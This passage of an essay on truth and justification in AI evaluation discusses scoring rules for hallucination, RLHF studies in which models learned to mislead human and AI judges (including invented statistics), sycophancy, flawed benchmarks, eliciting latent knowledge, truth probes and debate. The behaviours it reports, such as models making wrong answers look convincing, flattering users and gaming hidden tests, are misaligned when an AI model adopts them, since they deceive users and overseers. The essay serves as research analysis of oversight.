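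This answer is reasonable, but patients would have heard a confident recommendation that was wrong and a hedged dissent that was right, and many of them would have chosen the leeches. A stricter rule, such as "say only what is true", would not have helped them, because the same doctors would have decided which systems were following it.

Evans and colleagues took the danger of political capture more seriously than any other, and compared the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They described how it could happen gradually. A government appoints sympathetic judges to the body that rules on truthfulness, and those judges make some slanted rulings. Later judges follow the rulings as precedents, or decide new cases with help from AI systems that the body has already certified, so the slant outlasts the people who introduced it.

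They suggested having several evaluating bodies, so that no single group could control what counts as truthful, but pointed out that having more bodies also creates more chances for someone to capture one. Decentralised arrangements such as Wikipedia or prediction markets might be harder to capture, because they depend on many scattered people. They also proposed treating it as a warning sign if a standard forbids AI systems to express certain opinions no matter how many caveats the systems attach.

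The warning sign is useful because outsiders can look for it without first settling who is right about the forbidden opinion. But a captured body could, without forbidding any opinion, require a system to say "most experts disagree" whenever the system criticises the government, and decide for itself who the experts are.

### What developers ask of their own systems

So far, AI companies have largely written their own standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company intends its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour and says it is partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". A sentence in the *Model Spec* therefore describes what OpenAI is training for, and isn't evidence that its models already comply.

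The part that deals most directly with truth is titled "Seek the truth together". In a February 2025 summary of it, OpenAI compared the model to a high-integrity human assistant who helps users make their own best decisions and does not steer them with an agenda. In the terms used earlier, this treats truth as a goal of inquiry that the user and the model share, rather than requiring every answer to be true.

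OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty is closer to a rule for individual answers. The first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking uses both truth and justification. It depends most on whether the answer is right, but a model can't tell in advance which of its answers will be wrong, so in practice it has to decide whether to answer confidently, hedge, or say nothing based on how good its evidence is.

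OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The update therefore covers premises that are untrue and premises that lack justification. For example, if a user asks why a certain emperor banned chess, a model may have no evidence that he did and no proof that he didn't. The useful response is to say so before explaining anything.

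OpenAI decides what the document says, although it reports that it revised several parts after gathering public comments, including clarifying the language in "Seek the truth together". The document ranks instructions by authority. Rules at the top level, called Root, apply in every conversation. The lower levels are system, developer, user and guideline, in that order. OpenAI explained in 2025 that most of the document consists of guidelines, which developers and users can override. That flexibility makes sense for a system that also writes fiction and argues assigned sides in debates. How strictly a standard of truth binds a model therefore depends on the level at which OpenAI has placed it.

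Anthropic's standard for its Claude models is mainly honesty. The constitution it published for them in January 2026 says that Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone, including through white lies or misleading selections of true facts. This applies only to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay written at a user's request doesn't count as a lie. Claude should also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match its evidence. On contested political questions, it should give balanced information and by default keep its own opinions to itself. But where the evidence is clear, as it is about the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly, even when that is unwelcome.

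Evans and colleagues would point out that an honesty standard leaves a loophole, because a system can honestly state a falsehood it sincerely believes. In the constitution, Anthropic partly closes this loophole by asking Claude to care about the truth and follow the evidence where it leads, which in effect means avoiding delusion as well as dishonesty. Both requirements concern the model's internal workings, which outsiders can't easily examine. Anthropic writes the standard, trains the model on it and does much of the checking. An outside evaluator could more easily start by testing the model's statements, as the 2021 proposal recommends.

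### The US government as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the large language models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not build partisan judgments into a model's answers. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out.

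Read literally, the first principle calls for both truth and justification. The order gives no rule for cases where the two conflict, such as when a model follows reliable sources that turn out to be wrong. Evans and colleagues introduced the idea of negligence to deal with this case.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The guidance also tells agencies to ask sellers for documents, such as the model's acceptable-use policy and a summary of its training and testing, and for a way for users to report answers that break the principles. In practice, an agency judges a model largely by its paperwork and by complaints. Neither directly tests whether the model's answers are true, though a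 complaint can prompt someone to check a particular answer.

The agency buying a model decides whether the seller has complied, and the order provides for contracts that let the agency drop a noncompliant seller and charge it for removing the model. This is close to the situation that worried Evans and colleagues, because the government has political interests in many of the questions its officials will ask. The order is narrower than a Ministry of Truth, since it covers only what agencies buy and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. That protects the public less if companies decide that a separate model for the government isn't worth maintaining, because they will then have a commercial reason to give all their customers answers that federal officials accept.

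### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Under nearly all these standards, a system should admit when it isn't sure. But most of the tests developers use to measure their models reward guessing instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argued that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of somebody's birthday gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. It therefore scores best by always guessing, like a student in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. This scoring conflicts with OpenAI's own ranking, which places a confident wrong answer below no answer.

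Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model how confident it needs to be and setting the penalty to match. For a confidence threshold t, the instructions and scores are:

- Answer only if you are more than t confident.
- A right answer earns 1 point.
- A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points.
- "I don't know" earns 0 points.

If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns on average

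p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is zero when p equals t, positive when p is higher, and negative when p is lower. So a model maximizes its expected score by answering exactly when its confidence is above the threshold.

If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. For a model with 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should respond "I don't know". Under ordinary scoring, the expected scores would be 0.8 and 0.7 points, and both models would answer.

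Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the company's older o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy, the usual measure, the older model was slightly better. With t = 0.75, it would score 24 − 3 × 75 = −201 per hundred questions, and the newer one 22 − 3 × 26 = −56. The comparison is a little unfair, because neither model was told about a penalty. Still, most people relying on the answers would prefer the newer model, which was wrong about a third as often.

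Other researchers have since built similar scoring into tests and training. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. By the formula above, this corresponds to a threshold of 50%. When the test came out, only three of the models the company had tested scored above zero, so all the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. TruthRL, a training method that researchers described in September 2025, uses the same three values as rewards. The researchers reported that it reduced false answers by more than a quarter compared with ordinary training by reward. This suggests that models can learn when to decline, at least on questions similar to those in their training.

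The proposal separates truth from justification much as the distinction between success and permission did for human speakers. The model's confidence determines whether it should answer, but its score depends on whether the answer is right, or at least matches the reference answer, which may be wrong. A model that is 80% sure but answers wrongly loses three points even though it followed the instructions. Over many such questions, it still gains points if it is right 80% of the time. If it is right only 70% of the time, it loses points, so correcting its confidence would improve its score.

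A single threshold tests a model's calibration only near that threshold. With t = 0.75, a model gains nothing by distinguishing answers it is 80% sure of from answers it is 99% sure of, since it should give both. Evans and colleagues wanted systems that state probabilities to be calibrated at every level of confidence, so that when a system says it is 90% sure, for example, it is right about 90% of the time. Testers can get closer to that standard by asking the same questions with several different thresholds.

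Someone also has to choose the threshold for each use. In the curry example, 0.75 might be enough for the guest who merely dislikes cheese, but the guest with a deadly allergy might want 0.99, which deducts 99 points for a wrong answer. The formula converts either threshold into a penalty, but it doesn't determine how much risk the guest should have to accept.

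## Rewarding AI answers for being accepted

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed needs a reference answer, which the evaluation treats as correct. Nobody has written one for most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers often train models on approval instead. A judge, either a person or another model, accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted kinds of answer more common.

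This provides a test of Rorty's argument from practice, that trying to get things right and trying to justify one's claims are the same activity. If so, it should make little difference whether developers reward answers for being correct or for satisfying a competent judge. (Rorty was talking about a person deciding what to believe, so the match isn't exact. But the test doesn't require a language model to have beliefs or goals, because the developers have the goal and choose the reward.)

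### From approval to reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that it involves:

1. The reward that developers would like to use is correctness. Establishing it can take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for training.
2. The reward they can collect is a rating from people who have only a few minutes for each answer.
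3. The reward they train on is usually an automatic score. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate them. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

The automatic score depends on whether an answer looks right, so a wrong answer that looks as good as a correct one scores just as high. A model can raise its score by getting better at the task or by making its mistakes harder to notice, and training favours whichever is easier.

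### People as judges

Wen and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Thirty-five freelancers had the passage and three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already knew which answers were right.

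After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although correctness hardly changed. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model got better at the task, and its mistakes fooled people far less often.

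In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible during training. The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and the reward model was given none of the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to be persuasive even though it can't learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues gave a newer model the full passages and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

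They repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't read everything an answer depends on. That is a fair description of many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should be unable to read the passage. The people in the study did accept more wrong answers, so the danger is real, but the figures are a poor estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people.

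Judges may also approve of an answer because it pleases them. Chandna and colleagues distinguish the ratings of paid evaluators from those of users, and say that training on users' ratings has already produced misleading systems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the rewards that limited flattery.

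Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the flattering model.

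Rorty could reject all these judges. Someone who enjoys being told she is right is not "always willing to hear the other side", and neither is someone with three minutes to read a long passage. A fair test needs a judge who is competent and has all the necessary information.

### A judge that could solve the problems

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, comes closer to that test by using a language model to judge answers to grade-school arithmetic problems. Each problem contains everything needed to solve it. The main judge was Qwen3-4B, a small model that gets about 93% of the problems right when it works them out itself. The training went like this:

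1. The model writes four answers to each practice problem.
2. The same model then acts as a strict grader. It sees the problem and an answer with its working, but no reference answer.
3. Training takes an accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the accepted one.
4. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 new problems and also had a program compare each final answer with a reference answer. The judge never saw the reference answers, and they played no part in training.

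The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers went from 0.209 to 0.202. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained about the same. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and neatly set out, but contained arithmetic errors.

In a control experiment, Zhou kept the problems and the training method the same but rewarded answers that matched the reference answer. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy no longer grew, and accuracy rose slightly, by 0.03. This shows that the inflated acceptance came from rewarding acceptance, not from the training method.

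So the choice of reward made a practical difference, even though the judge could solve nearly all the problems. Rorty's argument fits the judge's position better than the developer's. When the judge graded an answer, it could check correctness only by forming a verdict, and it could not have separated its true verdicts from those that were only justified. The developer could compare those verdicts with something else, and had reason to do so.

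### How large the gap can get

Zhou also derives a limit on the gap between acceptance and accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the false-positive rate, and m the share of right answers that the judge mistakenly rejects. The judge accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is

p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

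p − a = (1 − a)f − am.

Since f can't be more than 1 and m can't be less than 0, the gap is at most 1 − a. In other words, a judge can't wrongly accept more answers than there are wrong answers.

In one of Zhou's runs, the judge ended up accepting 90.6% of wrong answers and about 96.5% of right ones. If a model gave 1,000 answers and 200 were right, a judge with those rates would accept about 725 wrong answers and 193 right ones, 918 in all. The gap between the share accepted and the share that were right would be 0.918 − 0.2 = 0.718, close to the maximum of 0.8.

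If 900 of the 1,000 answers were right, the same judge would accept about 959, and the gap would be only 0.059. The judge would be just as bad at catching errors, but there would be fewer errors to catch, so even a very poor judge can produce a small gap.

Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but when both rates come from the same set of answers, it follows from arithmetic and no experiment could violate it. The version that uses the model's accuracy before training could fail, because training might lower accuracy and leave more room for a gap. In Zhou's experiments, accuracy didn't fall much.

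The bound also explains why the main result needed unusual conditions. Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept accuracy low. When the models could reason, they started with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the starting accuracy was 0.893 and the gap was slightly negative, at −0.041, because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. Even so, in one arithmetic run with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

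All the models were small (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), and the effect didn't appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma, acceptance rose clearly in three of five runs and not in the other two. Zhou expects the danger to be greatest near the limit of what a model can do, where it makes many mistakes. That is plausible for larger models too, but experiments on grade-school arithmetic can't show how strong the effect would be in them.

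### More judges, or a judge that answers first

A follower of Rorty might look for a wider audience. Zhou did something similar by giving the same model's answers to judges from other developers and to larger judges, none of which were used in its training. In the run below, these judges' false-positive rates also rose.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
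| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Training a model to satisfy all three judges at once made matters worse. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy on the arithmetic did not change. The larger Qwen judge, which again had no part in the training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

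Requiring the judge to write down its own answer first worked much better than only telling it to check the solution. When Zhou told the judge, Qwen3-4B, to recompute the solution and reject an answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first and could accept only an answer that matched, it accepted 1.2% of them. The judge could see the answer under review in both cases.

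A judge that solves problems independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B gets about 7% of the problems wrong, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. The rate was 71.9% when the judge was supposed to recompute, so the answer it was judging evidently influenced its solution.

Independence may not explain the whole improvement, because the new procedure also replaced the judge's discretion with a matching rule. In the Gemma experiment, the independent solver could also reason and had up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), while the ordinary judge had only 256. The comparisons between recomputing and answering first used a smaller set of 128 problems.

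The remedy requires a judge that can do the task. In another experiment, Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge choose among them. This involved no training, but choosing from 16 programs instead of one still widened the gap between approval and correctness from 0.20 to 0.59. Writing its own solution first reduced the gap for a judge with 8 billion parameters, from 0.38 to 0.23. For the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. (Zhou did not test debate, in which a second AI system can point out errors to the judge.)

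Zhou also used an independent solver's verdicts as the reward for the arithmetic task. The solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model could no longer earn rewards by making mistakes look convincing. The model's accuracy stayed roughly the same, which suggests that a better judge can remove a bad incentive without teaching the model much arithmetic.

### The hidden check as another audience

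Rorty could accept all of these numbers. People wrote the reference answers and other people accepted them, so "accuracy stayed at 0.20" means that about 80% of the model's answers would not satisfy the people who accepted the reference answers. On this reading, Zhou found only that answers can please a careless judge without pleasing a better-informed one, which Rorty's cautionary use of "true" already allows for. Nobody in the experiment compared the answers with truth without relying on justification.

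Much of this reply is correct. Zhou says, for example, that the 581 answers counted as wrong that all three judges accepted in one run really are incorrect, because each reference answer is an unambiguous whole number. That makes it clear whether an answer matches the reference, but the reference itself could still be wrong.

There is some evidence that the reference is usually right, since Qwen3-4B agreed with it about 93% of the time when solving the problems independently. If the reference is right whenever the two agree and wrong whenever they disagree, the trained model's accuracy could be at most about 0.27, and the gap would still be about 0.67. Mistakes in the reference are therefore unlikely to explain Zhou's result. Rorty would point out that this argument is itself another justification offered to an audience.

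His reply is harder to maintain when the better-informed audience turns out to be wrong.

### When the reference answer is wrong

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review with help from AI systems flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update that followed in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the collection, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI doesn't say how many of these had wrong reference answers rather than other faults, such as unclear wording.

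Suppose one problem asks how many objects of a certain kind there are. The number is 1,204, but the problem's author missed a case and gave 1,190 as the reference answer. In 2025 a model answers 1,204 and the evaluation marks it wrong. In 2026 a reviewer finds the missing case and corrects the reference answer. What did it mean in 2025 for the reference answer to be wrong?

If "wrong" means "rejected by the accepted reference", the model's answer was wrong in 2025 and became right in 2026, although nobody changed that answer or the problem. On this account, the reviewer didn't discover a mistake in the reference, because there was no mistake until the reviewer changed the standard.

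Rorty's better answer is that a later audience would reject 1,190. This did happen, but only because somebody reviewed the answer. If Epoch had never looked again, the author would still have missed a case. Rorty could say that a better audience need only be possible. But then, as with Semmelweis's later audience, he has to say what makes it better, and here the answer is that it would have counted correctly. The reference answer of 1,190 was wrong in 2025 because there were 1,204 objects.

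Computer programs make this easier to see, because people can run them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. A program passes if it satisfies hidden tests, which take the place of a reference answer.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the full set. The audited problems were not a random sample, so the rate among the other 362 may be very different. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features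 that weren't in the problem description.

One problem is to change a tool that draws diagrams of computer code so that the diagrams show the types programmers have written beside their variables, such as "String" for text. The tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions. Someone could write a version that draws every diagram correctly and still fail because their function has a different name. The diagrams would have been correct before the audit as well as after it, and anyone could have checked them by running the tool.

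Models could also pass tests for the wrong reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. It passed partly because it knew what these tests would accept. A hidden check can therefore have the same weakness as Zhou's judge, although here the models had learned its requirements from public material.

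Rorty could answer that the auditors are simply the next audience, and that they can be wrong too. He would be right on the second point. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. It may be that every audit will need correcting.

But the auditors had better information, not just different opinions, because they went back to the problem descriptions and the code. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much this kind of access matters to AI judges. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system finds three passages, one of which gives a range of prices, but replies that the passages don't settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it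 in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it caught the error.

Across their experiments, the material a judge could see mattered more than which judge it was, even when one judge cost at least ten times as much as another. Feedback from a judge without the relevant material could also make answers worse. On a test of following instructions, a system met 84% of the requirements at first, but 70% after revising its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. When the researchers told it to revise with no feedback, it met 87%. The work is a company preprint, and most of the numerical predictions the researchers recorded in advance failed, so it supports the general pattern better than their explanation for it.

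Rorty's reply is right that the developers never have a list of truths to train on. They have only reference answers that somebody has accepted, and they can correct one check only by making another. But the reason to pay for an audit was that the old reference answers might be wrong, and a developer who cared only about acceptance would have had no reason to pay for one while everyone still accepted those answers.

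## Helping a weaker judge check a stronger system

The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could work out, with effort, what each program was supposed to do. A judge weaker than the system she is judging often can't do this. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would let her evaluate its work anyway.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, which usually means it shows the diamond on its pedestal.

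Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take it while a picture of it hangs in front of the camera, and the footage would look just as good. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on people staying ahead of a system that searches for actions that look good on every camera.

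The predictor has to take account of any picture in front of the lens to predict the footage correctly, so its calculations contain information about the theft that the footage lacks. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They consider training a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly in the hard ones.

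At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions.

| What happens | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
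| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture that nobody can detect | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only cases like those in the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. When people make mistakes, the simulator earns more reward because it copies them. For example, if people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

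The translator's answers depend on where the diamond is, to the extent that the predictor represents this correctly, while the simulator's depend on what would satisfy the people watching. The simulator's standard is a very pure form of justification to a community. As Rorty would expect, nothing in the training separates the two standards, but the owner discovers the difference when she opens the vault.

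Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest entry that tried to distinguish truthful reporters from human simulators by comparing pairs of situations. In the example, the footage is identical in both situations, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters for giving different answers, as a sign that they are sensitive to what is really happening. But a reporter could give different answers without getting either one right.

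*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this worry by proving that no training method that takes account only of behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest model, even with perfect feedback. In one example, a model learns to predict whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Every label in the training set is right, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs in other code. A model that predicts whether code works and a model that predicts what the engineer would say behave identically throughout training, so a method that takes account only of behaviour cannot distinguish them.

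This theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. Another factor might favour the honest model, for example if honest answers are simpler to compute. A companion theorem has a stronger result for cases where the engineer's mistakes get into the training set and follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as always missing the same kind of bug. In those cases, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is a simulator. Real models fall short of that ideal, so for them the theorem shows only that training pushes towards a simulator.

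Even an honest reporter would only tell people the answer to which the system assigns the highest probability. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are also true if the system is capable enough and has enough information, but someone who relies on the reporter has to assume that the system meets both conditions.

### Looking inside the model

The theorem applies to methods that consider only a model's answers, so one response is to examine its internal states. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can use statements they know to be true or false to fit a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a score. If the probe gives high scores to other true statements and low scores to other false ones, the researchers may have found where the model represents truth.

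Probes can find correct answers that a model doesn't give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes usually recovered the correct answer, whether or not the model gave it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although the right answer was "no" for half of them. A probe on its activations got 89.8% of the same questions right.

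The probe might have been solving the problems itself. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) checks for this by comparing probes with equally simple formulas fitted directly to the information in the prompt. In four of the five cases the researchers studied, probes estimated the hidden facts of a game better than the models' stated beliefs did.

It is harder to show that a probe tracks truth rather than something that usually accompanies it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. It also reports that the activations encoded whether people of a certain era believed a falsehood, and that this was almost independent of whether a statement was true. A model can therefore represent what people accept separately from what is true, which gives some hope of telling the two reporters apart.

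In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of statement, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. A probe fitted on one kind worked well on the other four, but its AUROC was only about 0.55 on flattery, where a model changed its answer after a user with impressive qualifications preferred a different one. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe fitted on all the kinds of case together, including flattery, did well on all of them.

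It is awkward for a truth probe to fail on flattery, because there the answer that pleases a person differs from the right one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains how such a failure can arise, using a game in which a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer is always the expected answer, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either.

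One model in the experiment lied to rivals every time. On those conversations, the probe fitted on allies scored an AUROC of 0.006, ranking the cases almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the expected answer would. The truth could still be recovered from the same activations, since a probe that Jayabahu fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on them.

The game is very simple, and the prompt states the secret number, so the probe may have found only a stored copy of that number. The second probe also had about twice as many examples. Still, the same ambiguity affects the reporters. Examining the inside of a model doesn't remove it if truth and the expected answer agree in every example used to fit the probe.

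To remove it, someone needs examples in which the two differ and must know which is which. The vault's owner could stage some thefts herself, hide them from the people who watch the footage, and label the cases correctly. That would help with any trick she can stage, but not with tricks too sophisticated for anyone to invent or recognise. A probe therefore gives a judge a reason to believe an answer, but that reason is only as strong as the assumption that the probe still tracks truth in cases nobody has been able to test.

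### Answers that can't all be true

A judge who can't check any single answer can still compare answers. Suppose the vault's system tells the owner that the diamond was in its case at noon, that nobody has opened the case since, and that the diamond isn't there now. If the diamond can leave only when someone opens the case, at least one of these answers is false. But the comparison doesn't show which. The case may have been empty at noon, someone may have opened it since, or the diamond may still be there. To find out, the owner needs more evidence, such as testimony from a guard who saw the diamond at noon and has stood beside the closed case ever since.

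This kind of check also works on probabilities. If the system gives a 70% chance that the diamond is there and a 40% chance that it isn't, at least one figure is wrong, although opening the vault would not show which.

Consistency checks can also set a minimum for how often a system is wrong. If a judge collects 300 answers in 100 separate groups of three and finds that 20 groups are inconsistent, at least 20 answers are false, or about 7%. This assumes only that her reasoning is right and that any background facts she used are true, such as that the case is the only way out. The actual error rate could be far higher, because a group of answers can be consistent and entirely false.

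The human simulator would pass most of these checks. If the footage fools people, they will believe that the diamond is there, the case is shut and the camera is working, and these beliefs are consistent with one another. Rewarding a system for consistency could therefore teach it to give consistent but false answers, much as training on a judge's approval can teach it to be convincing.

### Debate

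Once a judge knows that something is wrong, she needs help finding where. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could help by arguing against each other in front of her. In the simplest cases, they narrow their dispute to one small step, which she checks.

Suppose that system A reports that 1,024 invoices come to £731,402, system B disagrees, and the judge has time to read a single invoice.

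1. A divides the invoices into two halves and states a total for each. The judge checks that the two totals add up to £731,402.
2. B picks the half whose total it disputes.
3. A divides that half in two and states a total for each part. The judge again checks the addition, and B picks again.
4. After ten divisions, B picks a single invoice for which A has stated the amount. The judge reads it. A wins if the amount is right, and B wins if it isn't.

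If A's overall total is wrong, at least one of the two halves has a wrong total, since two right totals would add up to the right answer. A competent B can pick a half with a wrong total at every stage, until only one invoice is left and A has misstated its amount. If A's overall total is right and A divides it correctly each time, B loses whichever parts it picks. The judge has done ten short additions and read one invoice. With twice as many invoices, she would need only one more round.

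The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If one system presents evidence to a judge with limited time, she can confirm any answer that has a short proof, such as a completed sudoku. Problems with such answers form the class NP. If two systems debate in front of her and neither makes mistakes, she can also settle the problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took.

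In a chess puzzle, one sequence of moves that ends in checkmate does not prove that White can force checkmate in three moves, because Black might have replied differently. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a judge checking every possibility would have to consider roughly 24 million sequences. But if A plays White and B plays Black, the judge has to look only at the sequence they play. If White has a forced win, A can reach checkmate whatever B does, and otherwise B can escape.

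The judge therefore reaches the truth if the debaters play well enough and she judges the last step correctly. If B overlooks Black's escape, the judge will reach the wrong verdict without having made a mistake herself. B may also be able to tell that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. This can't happen with the invoices, because B can add them up, but it could easily happen with an argument that has a thousand plausible steps. Researchers have proposed forms of debate that should make such arguments less effective.

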